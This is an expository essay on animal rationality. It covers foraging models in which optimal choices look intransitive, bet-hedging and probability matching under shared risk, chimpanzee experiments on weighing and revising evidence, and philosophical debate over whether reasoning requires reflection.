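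The bird does not choose the bush first, but adding the bush still reverses its choice between A and B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also violates regularity, because adding an option raised A's share of choices from 0% to 100%.

All this depends on the bush still being there ten seconds later. In nature, food that is present now is often present a little later, so an animal can treat the options it has now as information about the future. Alasdair Houston, a biologist at Bristol, and his colleagues have developed this idea in several models. His *Natural selection and context-dependent values* (Houston, 1997) is an early contribution.

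Predators can also make an unchosen option matter. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues describe foragers that must balance the danger of starving against the danger of being eaten. A risky but rich source of food can act as insurance, because an animal that knows it can go there in an emergency can feed somewhere safer for now. Pete Trimmer showed in a 2013 model that the best choice can therefore violate regularity.

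As an invented example, suppose a bird has two feeding periods before nightfall and needs two units of food to survive the night. In a thicket it is safe but has only a 50% chance of finding one unit per period. At the edge of the wood it always finds one unit but has a 10% risk of being killed each time. If these are the only places, it should feed at the edge both times, which gives it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving. If it starts in the thicket and then moves to the edge, its chance is only 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, because half the time it finds nothing in the thicket and later starves.

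If there is also an open field, where the bird always finds two units but has a 20% risk of being killed, it can start in the thicket, then move to the edge if it finds food and to the field if it doesn't. Its chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85%, better than starting at the edge (81%) or in the field (80%). Adding the field has made the thicket the best first choice. If the field were available only in the first period, the bird couldn't use it after failing to find food in the thicket, so it should start at the edge.

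### A circle without a change of hunger

The bird's reserves matter in that example, and economists already accept that preferences can change with the chooser's state. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled an animal that simply maximises its rate of food gain when foods can disappear and reappear with various probabilities. They found that it can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

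Huneman and Martens give a simplified version. Food A has 20 units of energy and takes 20 units of time to eat, B has 8 and takes 5, and C has 18 and takes 10. A and C disappear almost at once if the animal doesn't take them, but B stays if it is there at the start. Foods missing at the start never appear. The table shows how much energy the animal can get in 20 units of time.

| Foods on offer | Energy from each first choice | Best first choice |
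| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A: 20; B four times: 32 | B |
| B and C | B four times: 32; C, then B twice: 34 | C |
| A and C | A: 20; C, then nothing: 18 | A |
| A, B and C | A: 20; B four times: 32; C, then B twice: 34 | C |

The animal should take B over A, C over B, and A over C, so its choices form a cycle. Adding B as an option also reverses its choice between A and C.

The formula E − γh explains why. When B is available, the animal can always gain 8/5 = 1.6 units of energy per unit of time, so γ is 1.6, A is worth 20 − 32 = −12 and C is worth 18 − 16 = 2. Without B, the animal has nothing else to eat, so γ is 0, A is worth 20 and C is worth 18. The choices form a circle because γ falls to 0 in the one pair that lacks B.

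According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model needs two assumptions: present options must indicate what will be available soon, and at least one option must take a different amount of time from the others. Both conditions are common outside foraging. The university gives the example of a small developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. She may prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but prefer A when a third house is also available, because the houses take different times to renovate.

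Animals that break these conditions may not be using the menu in this way. Fawcett and colleagues point out that in the usual experiments the options on offer do not predict later ones, so the animals would have to be responding as if they did. The idea does fit the hummingbirds whose preference shifted towards the large, weak drink when the experimenters added a poor one. If a poor flower now means poor flowers later, γ is lower, and a low γ favours a bigger drink that takes longer. But hunger could produce the same shift, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

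In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), Tanya Latty, who has found breaches of independence in slime moulds, suggests a more direct test, which is to train animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities. Fawcett and colleagues expect many biases to be stronger in species that rely on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazing animals. Comparing species would test this, provided researchers also reported cases where they found no bias.

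Waksberg and colleagues used an earlier model to argue that irregular choosers could outcompete rational ones even when present options carried no information about later ones. Fawcett and colleagues reply that this model allowed only rules that ignored the animal's energy reserves, which excluded the best rule. The model is therefore weak evidence of what natural selection would favour.

### Good years and bad years

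So far the animal has been maximising food or its chance of survival. When conditions vary between generations, it is less obvious what a fitness maximiser should maximise.

Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and some birds nest by a river, where they average four chicks each in a dry year but only half a chick in a wet one. Other birds nest on high ground and average 1.5 chicks each in every year. Suppose also that each bird breeds once and its chicks inherit its nesting habit. Across dry and wet years, the river birds average 2.25 chicks, which looks much better.

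But population growth multiplies from one generation to the next. After one dry and one wet year, the river birds have multiplied by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the high-ground birds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The river birds' growth per generation is √2, about 1.41, which is the geometric mean of 4 and 0.5. After ten dry years and ten wet ones, in any order, a river bird has about 1,000 descendants and a high-ground bird about 3,300. Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging when it lowers average reproductive success but also makes it vary less between generations.

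This happens only if all the river birds have their bad years at the same time. Suppose that instead of a flood, a fox robs half the river nests at random each year. In a large population, half the river birds then raise four chicks and half raise 0.5, so their numbers multiply by 2.25 every year and they overtake the high-ground birds.

A bird nesting by the river has an even chance of 4 or 0.5 chicks, whether the danger is a fox or a flood. In expected-utility theory, a gamble's value depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities, so the two river sites must be equally valuable. But selection favours the fox site over high ground, and high ground over the flood site. No way of assigning utilities to numbers of chicks can produce that ranking.

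If all the risks are shared, a simple fix is to use the logarithm of the number of chicks as the utility. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so an animal that maximises it will choose high ground over the flood site. Huneman and Martens, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, explain that this no longer works when some risks are shared and others are independent. Still, the ranking of the three sites does not go in a circle, so a bird that followed it would be E-rational in the basic sense, like the bettor who dislikes unknown odds.

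### Choosing at random

A third type of bird can grow faster than either of the others by using both sites. Suppose each of its members nests by the flood-prone river with a probability of 45% and on high ground otherwise. In a dry year they average 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 2.625 chicks, and in a wet year 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 1.05. The type grows by a factor of √(2.625 × 1.05), or about 1.66, per generation, and no other mixture of the two sites does better.

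Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, study mixtures of this kind. In their model, each individual chooses once in its life between two actions, and its offspring inherit its probability of choosing each. In their main example, a bird can nest in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 75% chance of being sunny, in which case valley birds have three offspring and plateau birds have none. When it rains, the results are reversed.

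A bird does best on average by nesting in the valley, where it can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. But any type that always nests in the valley dies out the first time it rains. The fastest-growing type nests in the valley 75% of the time, matching the probability of sun. Brennan and Lo simulated five types, starting with ten birds of each. The table shows four of them.

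| Chance of nesting in the valley | Generation 13 | Generation 14 | Generation 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 462 | 768 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 31,149 | 69,954 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 435 | 1,155 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 15,943,230 | 0 | 0 |

For 13 generations the birds that always chose the valley were far ahead, and then it rained.

Brennan and Lo suggest that this explains probability matching, the habit people showed when guessing symbols in Simon's example. In their model, such a habit can evolve, but only under fairly special conditions. The birds must share the risk, since birds with independent risks do best by always nesting in the valley. Exact matching also requires a particular relation between how much better the valley is in sun and how much worse it is in rain. Other values favour different mixtures, or always choosing the same site. Someone guessing symbols in a laboratory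 faces no shared risk to her offspring, so she would have to be using a habit that evolved for other decisions.

The model is also weaker evidence for inconsistent choice than it seems. Each bird nests only once, so it can't contradict itself, although birds of the same type choose differently in the same situation. The model implies inconsistent individuals only if we assume that an animal with many choices to make uses the same random rule each time.

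Even then, its behaviour can be described as consistent. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, proposed measuring success by relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the population's average for that year. Suppose every bird belongs to the type that nests by the river 45% of the time. A river nest then scores 4/2.625 = 1.52 in a dry year and 0.5/1.05 = 0.48 in a wet one, an average of 1. A nest on high ground scores 0.57 and 1.43, also an average of 1. The two sites are equally good for any one bird, so switching between them is no more inconsistent than eating an apple one day and a pear the next when you like them equally.

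Okasha objects that relative fitness depends on how many birds of each type there are, which an individual is unlikely to know. Huneman and Martens conclude that in such cases we shouldn't assume the animal is B-rational. This seems too strict if the population's make-up is stable, because selection can then fix the right probability without any bird knowing why it is right. Huneman and Martens answer that this makes natural selection the rational chooser instead of the bird, but Kacelnik's definition of B-rationality requires only that the behaviour maximise fitness. The objection is stronger if the mix of types keeps changing, since the best choice then changes too and the birds have no way to follow it.

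Shared risk can also affect how an animal responds to uncertainty. Fawcett and colleagues describe models in which selection favours animals that behave as if conditions were worse than they are, because bad years have the greatest effect on long-term growth. Other conditions favour optimism. Suppose an animal must survive a long season in which predators are either numerous throughout or scarce throughout, and it can't tell which. If they are numerous, it will almost certainly die however careful it is. Its caution makes a difference only if they are scarce, so it should behave as though they were. A philosopher would say that a person who believed without evidence that predators were scarce was irrational, but the animal's behaviour is B-rational.

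### Side effects of good rules

In the models above, the inconsistent choice is the best one, but selection can also produce inconsistency as a side effect. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses both possibilities. A rule that works well where it evolved may work badly in a new environment such as a laboratory, or biologists may have been wrong about what is optimal because they studied the decision in too simple a setting.

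The starlings that gave up food for early news seem to illustrate the side-effect explanation, and Huneman and Martens describe two versions of it. In a mismatch, conditions have changed since the rule evolved. Hummingbirds may have evolved a way of comparing two flowers that fails with three, for example. In a trade-off, a rule that saves time or effort makes occasional mistakes but does better overall. Suppose every meal takes 9 seconds to eat and the best is worth 10 units. A careful rule spends 2 seconds choosing and always finds the best meal, so it yields 10 units every 11 seconds, or 0.91 per second. A quick rule spends 1 second choosing but picks a meal worth only 8 units one time in 20, so it yields an average of 9.9 units every 10 seconds, or 0.99 per second. Selection would favour the quick rule, even if its mistakes were sometimes inconsistent with its other choices.

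The worm *C. elegans* may be a case of this sort. Iwanir and colleagues offered worms isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and a third option at once. When the third option was a plain buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% of the worms chose trimethylthiazole itself. The cause is probably the same interference between smells that made the worms' preferences circular. An animal with only 302 neurons may benefit from having one neuron respond to several smells, but nobody has shown that the interference helps the worm, or that avoiding it would have drawbacks.

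Huneman and Martens warn that a biologist can always explain an odd choice as a side effect of doing well in more common situations, unless someone has measured how common those situations are. Explanations based on the menu are easier to test, because they predict that the inconsistency will depend on whether present options indicate later ones. D'Onofrio and colleagues are right that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence", but this doesn't tell us which of an animal's inconsistencies are useful.

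Both explanations can apply to the same rule. A bird that uses the menu to predict what it will find next may be choosing as well as possible in a wood. In an aviary, where an experimenter decides what comes next, the same rule makes its choices inconsistent without improving them.

### Describing options by what follows

Huneman and Martens think the contradiction in the foraging example is only apparent. They compare it to Sen's guest, who declines tea when the host also offers cocaine. "Taking C" leads to different things depending on the menu, so the animal is really choosing between four outcomes: C followed by B twice (34 units), B four times (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). It always picks the highest available, so its preferences are not circular. The economist Herbert Gintis makes a similar point in the Nature News article, saying the results are not anomalous because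 there are really more than three options.

Fawcett and colleagues reach much the same position by noting that the economists' conditions apply to one-off choices, whereas an animal makes a long series of choices. We can still treat the animal as having made a single choice among rules for what to do in every situation it might meet. If it has the best rule, it is consistent in that sense, even if the rule leads it to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

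So Kacelnik's argument holds if the options are whole rules or their outcomes, but fails if they are the flowers or foods that an experimenter offers the animal. Defending the first version means losing what made E-rationality attractive, which was that anyone could check a record of choices without knowing anything about the chooser. To describe the outcomes, an observer has to know which foods will last, how long each takes to eat, and whether the animal's surroundings make the menu a reliable guide.

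The redescribed test is also much easier to pass. The three two-way menus in the example are now A or four Bs, four Bs or C with two Bs, and A or C alone. Because C with two Bs and C alone are different options, no pattern of choices from these menus could be circular. An animal that always chose the worst option would pass as easily as one that always chose the best. The two would still differ in energy gain, but that is the biologist's standard, not the economist's.

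The ordinary form of transitivity also becomes much less useful. The University of Bristol notes that somebody who prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple need not prefer the orange to the apple, if the fruits take different times to eat and the choice on offer affects what comes later. An economist has to find out about both before predicting that person's choice.

This redescription is still better than the trick of putting dates on apples, because it makes predictions that could be false. In the foraging example, B should reverse the choice between A and C only if B will still be there after the animal has eaten C. A researcher could test this with the kind of experiment Latty suggests, first letting B persist and then, for the same animal, making it vanish as quickly as the others. If the animal returns to choosing A over C once it has had time to learn the change, it was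 taking the future into account. If it keeps choosing C, its choices are inconsistent even when described by their consequences, and the more likely explanation is that they are a side effect of a rule that worked elsewhere.

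## Do any animals reason?

When a bird's best choices are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), the bird doesn't need to know why. Natural selection can supply the rule it follows, which is enough for economists and biologists. PP-rationality also requires appropriate reasoning, so anyone who applies that standard to animals has to say whether they reason and how an observer could find out.

### Why Kacelnik doubted that anyone could tell

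Kacelnik was pessimistic about this, since nobody can observe an animal's beliefs or the reasoning behind them.

Starzak and Newen address part of this question, which is how researchers can tell what an animal believes. Nobody has direct access to an animal's mind, so researchers have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. The inference is justified if the belief explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do. Suppose a dog watches its owner put a ball behind the sofa, and the owner then secretly moves the ball. If the dog runs to the sofa an hour later, smell cannot explain its behaviour, but a memory of seeing the ball put there can. People infer one another's beliefs in much the same way.

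Reasoning is harder to establish than belief, because something in an animal's head can represent a fact and cause behaviour without any reasoning. A desert ant looking for food keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest, so it can run straight home. Something in the ant represents the nest's position, but it may work more like a car's mileage counter than like a person thinking about the way home.

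The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the simplest kind of representation "pushmi-pullyu". Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, explains that these representations describe the world and direct the animal's action at once. An alarm call, for example, might mean both "there is an eagle" and "take cover". The animal therefore doesn't have to combine separate beliefs and desires to work out what to do. Millikan suggests that many non-human animals, perhaps all, have only this kind of representation.

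An animal might pass a test of logic without reasoning. Blaisdell (2018) describes a test of transitive inference, in which an animal is rewarded for choosing A over B and B over C, then chooses between A and C for the first time. Choosing A looks like a deduction, and the ability would be useful in a dominance hierarchy, where an animal that has lost to B and seen A beat B should avoid fighting A. But in training A was always rewarded and C never was, so an animal that simply prefers whatever has been rewarded will also choose A. Researchers can use a longer series and test B against D, each of which was rewarded against one neighbour but not the other. Even then, B may have become more appealing by appearing beside A.

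### Betty's hook

Kacelnik's own test case was Betty, the New Caledonian crow. In 2002 he and two colleagues reported that she had bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food by its handle from the bottom of a vertical tube. The researchers had meant to test whether the crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one, but the other crow flew off with the hooked one. Betty made her hook by wedging one end of the straight wire and pulling the other end sideways with her bill. In later trials with only straight wire, she repeatedly made hooks and retrieved the bucket.

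Many people took this as a case of insight, in which Betty pictured the tool she needed and then made it. If so, she was a strong candidate for PP-rationality. The best evidence for insight was that she seemed to have invented the technique, since nobody had trained her to bend anything and wire is not found naturally in forests.

In 2016 Christian Rutz and his colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows, the same species as Betty, also bend their tools. They kept the birds briefly in aviaries with the plant material the species uses to make hooked sticks, and saw some of them bend the shafts into a curve by a method like Betty's. Bending is therefore something New Caledonian crows do naturally, and Betty may have applied a habit to a new material without picturing a hook. The finding removes the main reason for thinking she had insight, though it does not prove she lacked it.

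In an earlier paper, the Oxford crow researchers (Bluff et al., 2007) report that young crows start using tools without having had a chance to learn from others, that adults can make or choose tools of the right length or width, and that at least one crow could both bend and unbend an unfamiliar material to suit the task. A habit of bending sticks does not obviously explain the unbending. Still, the researchers conclude that none of this proves crows understand physical causes, because they cannot rule out inherited tendencies and other simple explanations.

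The psychologist Daniel Povinelli proposed that chimpanzees notice which events go together and act on those regularities, without any idea of hidden causes such as force or gravity. Taylor (2020) thinks New Caledonian crows are an excellent species for testing how widely this proposal applies, because they make more sophisticated tools in the wild than chimpanzees do. If any bird grasped hidden causes, it would probably be this one. But we can't tell from a working tool whether its maker understood why it works.

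### Changing a chimpanzee's evidence

Researchers can learn more by changing an animal's reasons and watching whether it changes its mind. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that did this with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 animals took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

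In every experiment the chimpanzees had to find food in one of several boxes. In the first, the experimenter gave a strong clue by turning one box round so that the chimpanzee could see the food through a glass pane, and a weak clue by shaking the other box so that something moved inside. The chimpanzee got one clue, chose a box, then got the clue for the other box and chose again. Each animal got the clues in both orders several times. On a few extra trials it got the reward after its first choice, which gave it a reason to take that choice seriously.

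In the second experiment, the shaking sound was the strong clue and a trail of food leading towards a box was the weak one. An animal that always trusted its eyes over its ears would therefore have passed the first experiment and failed the second.

The 15 chimpanzees in these experiments switched boxes more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, reports χ² = 14.03 for the first experiment and 20.52 for the second (p < .001 for both). The χ² statistic measures how far the results depart from those expected if the order made no difference, and here values above 3.84 are statistically significant.

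The researchers compared the animals with a formal model of a rational chooser. The model adds up the strengths of the clues for a box, subtracts the strengths of those for the other box, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a probability of choosing the box. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the strong clue is worth 1.5 and the weak one 0.5. If the strong clue comes first, the chimpanzee has a 93% chance of choosing that box. The weak clue for the other box then reduces the total to 1.0 and the chance to 84%, so the chimpanzee will probably stay with its first choice. If the weak clue comes first, the chimpanzee has a 69% chance of following it. The strong clue for the other box then reduces the total to −1.0, and the chimpanzee will probably switch, because it now has an 84% chance of choosing the other box. A rational chooser's final probabilities are the same whichever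 clue comes first.

The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* list the rival models that the team fitted to the same choices. Three of these models make simple predictions.

| Explanation | Weak clue first | Strong clue first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The animal weighs both clues | Switches | Stays |
| It sticks to its first belief | Stays | Stays |
| It follows the latest clue | Switches | Switches |
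| It ignores the clues | Chooses at random | Chooses at random |

Only the explanation in the first row predicts that the order matters. A fourth rival explanation, cue salience, is harder to exclude. Seeing an apple clearly is better evidence than hearing a rattle, but it is also more exciting, so an animal drawn to whatever caught its attention most could behave just like one that weighed the evidence. The remaining experiments make this explanation less plausible.

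The third experiment tested whether the chimpanzees noticed the weak clue when they also had a stronger one. They got a strong clue for one box, a weak clue for another and none for a third. The experimenter then removed the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the one with the weak clue.

In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzee heard food in one box, saw food in the other and chose between them. It then heard the first box again. In one condition the experimenter shook the box both times, so the second rattle gave no new information. In the other, the chimpanzee heard food drop into the box each time, so the second sound did. The animals changed their minds more often in the second condition, which fits the idea that they kept track of what they already knew. But a second drop may also suggest that the box now holds more food, which would be a good reason to switch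 even for an animal that didn't think about its evidence.

The fifth experiment tested how 22 chimpanzees handled evidence about evidence. The animals got a weak clue for one box and a strong clue for the other. If a chimpanzee did not follow the strong clue, the researchers stopped the trial and repeated it later. Otherwise, they showed the animal something that either undermined the strong clue or left it intact. When the strong clue was food behind blurry glass, for example, the experimenter revealed a pane with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a plain transparent one. When the strong clue was a rattle, the experimenter took out a stone, which could have made the sound, or a leaf, which could not.

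The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to the other box after the picture or the stone (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between sights and sounds. Engelmann told 404 Media that nobody on the team had really believed the animals would do it.

A simpler explanation is that chimpanzees avoid boxes that contain stones or pictures. To test this, Schleihauf and colleagues ran trials in which the animals saw the stone or picture with no earlier clues, and fitted a model in which the stone or picture alone determined the choice. They also coded the boxes' positions from video or records to check whether the experimenter had accidentally given the answer away. They conclude that the chimpanzees weighed the evidence within "a reflective process".

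The salience explanation has particular difficulty explaining the picture result. A picture of an apple looks like an apple, so an animal that followed whatever looked most like food should have stayed. The stone result also counts against a broad reading of Povinelli's idea, because the chimpanzees seem to have connected the rattle with an object they had not yet seen. But a hidden stone is a much easier cause to grasp than gravity.

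The 2026 abstract adds an experiment on disagreement, also with 22 chimpanzees. Each animal chose a box, with or without evidence. A competitor then chose the other box, and the chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it could not see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. The result was just significant (z = 2.02, p = .043), so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The team is also running the earlier experiment with capuchins, baboons, rhesus macaques and young children.

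### Doubt and double-checking

Other experiments examine metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees search for food in two cups, sometimes after seeing where the food went and sometimes not. Once a chimpanzee had picked a cup, the researchers offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. Chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen the food go in, as if they knew they were guessing.

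In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) presented two equally good pieces of evidence that conflicted. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, they used two boxes with windows in their sides, each holding a reward, one bigger than the other. After an ape chose, the researchers turned the boxes to show the rewards through other windows, where lenses could make them look larger or smaller. When the new view contradicted the first choice, the apes looked in from the top before deciding. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not.

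O'Madagain and colleagues argue that the apes were examining the reasons for their beliefs, noting that they looked first in the box they had originally favoured. But an unsure animal might also look again and start with the box it liked better, so the order of checking is suggestive but not decisive. In a second experiment, a partner saw the contents and pointed to a box. Chimpanzees ignored a partner who disagreed with them, whereas children of all ages tended to check again. This seems at odds with the 2026 result, unless chimpanzees pay more attention to a competitor's choice than to a partner's pointing.

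Chimpanzees do less well when a problem calls for strict logic. In one task there are two pairs of cups, and each pair holds one piece of food. If the experimenter opens an empty cup, its partner must hold food, so a logical animal would always pick the partner. If the opened cup holds food, its partner must be empty, so a logical animal would always choose from the other pair. An animal choosing at random among the three remaining cups would choose from the other pair about two-thirds of the time in either case.

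*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* cites an earlier study by Engelmann and colleagues in which chimpanzees switched 52% of the time after seeing an empty cup and 85% after seeing a full one. Both figures differ from 66% in the right direction, but a perfect reasoner would never have switched in the first case and always switched in the second. In the newer study, a mixed group of great apes switched 60% and 69% of the time, and the chimpanzees in the group did not show the effect. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees reason about probabilities and have no concept of certainty. That would explain why they can weigh the sound of a rattle against a glimpse but miss a deduction that most adults would find obvious.

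### Whether reasoning needs reflection

Some philosophers would not call any of this rational belief. In 1982 Davidson described a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. The man is surprised because he notices that his belief was false. Davidson argued that such surprise requires the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false, and that a creature without this concept has no beliefs at all. He thought only creatures that communicate in language could have the concept.

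John McDowell is less severe about animals but reaches a similar conclusion. A gazelle that runs from a rustle in the bushes is responding to a reason, namely danger. But it cannot step back from the urge to run and ask whether the rustle is a good reason to run, and McDowell thinks full rationality requires that ability.

This standard excludes young children too. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues point out in *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) that if a rational believer must be able to answer the question "why do you believe that?", children become rational only between the ages of about five and seven. Defenders of the standard accept that younger children and animals respond intelligently to new information, but deny that these responses involve the self-understanding that makes adults rational.

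Other philosophers require less for rationality, as Hurley does with her islands of practical rationality. In the same 2006 book, Fred Dretske proposed a minimal rationality, which requires only that the content of a thought explain what the animal does. For example, a bird that has eaten one foul-tasting butterfly may then avoid a harmless species that looks the same. Its belief that the harmless butterfly tastes bad is false, but that belief explains why the bird leaves it alone. The bird needn't think about the belief or have a good reason for it.

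Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, objects to starting from people's explanations of their own actions, because these are often wrong. For instance, patients with one brain disorder cannot help copying other people's gestures, but may say they did so to achieve some result. Proust asks instead what an organism needs in order to control its behaviour in a changing environment. She counts an animal as rational if it uses its cognitive abilities to stay alive and meet its needs, and can revise a bad strategy when it sees the results. This definition makes rationality largely a matter of biology, but excludes bacteria, which keep themselves alive without cognition.

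Proust argues that metacognition does not require thoughts about thoughts. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue senses that she knows it before she forms any opinion about her memory. An ape that peeks into a box could similarly sense that its decision is shaky without thinking "my belief may be false". Psychologists have a related dispute about whether people who feel uneasy after saying that the ball costs 10 cents are sensing the principle they have broken.

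Blakey, Melis and colleagues look for a kind of reflection that doesn't need words. They distinguish two ways of losing a belief. Suppose you believe there are apples in the cupboard because you saw them there. If you look again and the cupboard is empty, you have evidence that the belief is false. Melis and other philosophers call this an overriding defeater, and an animal can respond to it automatically. But suppose you learn that somebody put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee before you looked. This is an undermining defeater. It suggests that seeing apples was a poor reason to believe they were there, but not that the cupboard is empty. Blakey and colleagues argue that to respond to it you have to identify what you saw as your evidence and judge that it may be misleading, which is a basic form of reflection.

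On this view, the last of the five chimpanzee experiments is the most important. Engelmann (2025) says it shows that chimpanzees explicitly represent the connection between evidence and hypothesis. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and was not part of the team, agrees in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the animals are doing something complex, but he doesn't claim to know what form their thoughts take. They may think mainly in pictures.

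The experiment can also be explained by reasoning without reflection. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle may think that something in the box made the noise, and that it was probably food. When a stone comes out, the animal learns what made the noise and no longer has a reason to expect food. These thoughts are all about the box. The chimpanzee has to know that food and stones both rattle, but it does not have to think about its own belief or its reasons for holding it. Similarly, the animals that accepted a smaller reward could have been thinking about the cups ("it might be in either") and not about themselves. This still requires much more than Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations allow, because the animal has to combine several pieces of information to reach a new conclusion.

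### What would count as evidence

Blakey and colleagues tried to test reflection in 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs, using a method that doesn't depend on one object explaining another. Two people each indicated which of two screens hid a reward. One person was always right, and the other was right only half the time. Both then switched to a new signal, such as making a sound instead of crouching, and later switched again. A subject that had decided a person was unreliable should be wary of each new signal from the beginning, while one that had only learned to distrust a particular signal would have to start afresh each time.

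Dogs, pigs and two-year-old children were no more willing to follow the reliable person than the unreliable one. All three groups became less willing to follow anyone in later trials, which may mean that they had begun to doubt the signals in general. Since the children failed too, the result may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the abilities of animals. The test would be worth trying with chimpanzees, who seem to understand evidence from objects better than evidence from people.

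If chimpanzees passed, a sceptic could still say that they had only learned a fact about the world, that this person's signals are worthless. A version of the pill in the coffee would be more convincing. Suppose a chimpanzee learned that a certain visor made stones look like pieces of apple. If it then saw what looked like apple while wearing the visor, and relied on a weaker clue instead, its reason for doubt would concern its own vision rather than the contents of the box. That would be good evidence of reflection, especially on the first trial, before the animal could learn from its mistakes.

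An experimenter could test a simpler explanation by shaking a box, letting the chimpanzee watch a stone go in afterwards, and then taking the stone out. That stone cannot have caused the rattle, so an animal that weighs evidence should still believe that the box holds food. If the chimpanzee switched as often as in the fifth experiment, it would probably be responding to the stone itself, and the evidence that chimpanzees reason at all would be much weaker.

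No experiment of this kind would persuade Davidson, because he argues that having beliefs requires language. McDowell could accept the visor result as a sign that a chimpanzee can doubt what it sees, and still ask whether it can consider what it ought to believe. Dretske and Proust could call the chimpanzees rational on the existing results, and would say the same of many animals that have never been in a laboratory.

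## Should there be one definition of rationality?

Davidson and Dretske could agree about everything chimpanzees do and still disagree about whether to call them rational. Kacelnik expected such disagreements to last. In his 2006 chapter, he concluded that no single definition could serve all researchers, but that they could and should agree on what each definition means and what justifies using it. Some writers would rather drop consistency as a standard, others want to find one definition that covers every case, and others would let each field set a standard that suits its aims.

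### Keeping several definitions

The publisher's abstract of Kacelnik's chapter recommends an outcome-based notion of rationality for animals, while the chapter's ending is more neutral. The two are compatible, since researchers can keep three definitions and still prefer one for a particular kind of work. But Kacelnik's main objection to PP-rationality was that nobody can observe reasoning, and the chimpanzee experiments weaken that objection. Researchers learned something about how the chimpanzees reached their choices by changing the evidence available to them. The recommendation also leaves open whether to judge an animal's choices by their consistency or by whether they serve its fitness.

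Zilhão shows how separate definitions can clear up an argument. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a reward and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair. In a 2007 version for chimpanzees by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, the proposers almost always made selfish offers, and the responders accepted almost anything above zero. Based on findings of this kind, Stanovich argued that animals fit the economists' model better than people do, because the complexity of human minds gets in the way.

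Zilhão replies that Stanovich switches between two meanings of "rational". Stanovich assumes that animals maximise their fitness (B-rationality) and therefore choose consistently (E-rationality), but natural selection can favour choices that look inconsistent. The game doesn't show that chimpanzees are more consistent than people either. Someone who rejects every offer below a third because she dislikes unfairness is as consistent as a chimpanzee that accepts them all.

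In *Rationality and Intransitivity*, Veit (2024) applies Kacelnik's conclusion to a single axiom, arguing that nobody can say in general whether rational preferences must be transitive. Davidson thought they must, and compared preference with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, or "longer" has lost its meaning. The economist Paul Anand answered with a comparison from sport, in which a low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top one. Veit thinks neither comparison settles what preferences are like.

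Veit treats transitivity as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification that helps with some tasks and misleads in others. Economists need it to assign utilities to options. In a 2007 model by Houston, McNamara and Steer, however, animals choose between food sources that differ in danger and in the chance of finding food. Their best strategy for surviving the winter includes circular choices when their energy reserves are intermediate, so assuming transitivity would mislead a biologist studying them. Veit also recalls that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn hoped in 1991 that research would identify the most viable models of intransitive preference. Economists produced many models instead, which Veit counts as a success because different models suit different purposes.

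This is a sensible view of models, but its users still need to know when it is fair to demand transitivity. Research on animals gives a fairly definite answer. Circular preferences count against a chooser if its condition stays the same and the available options give no information about what it will find later. Without conditions like these, pluralism would let anyone excuse a bad choice by picking a definition that the choice meets.

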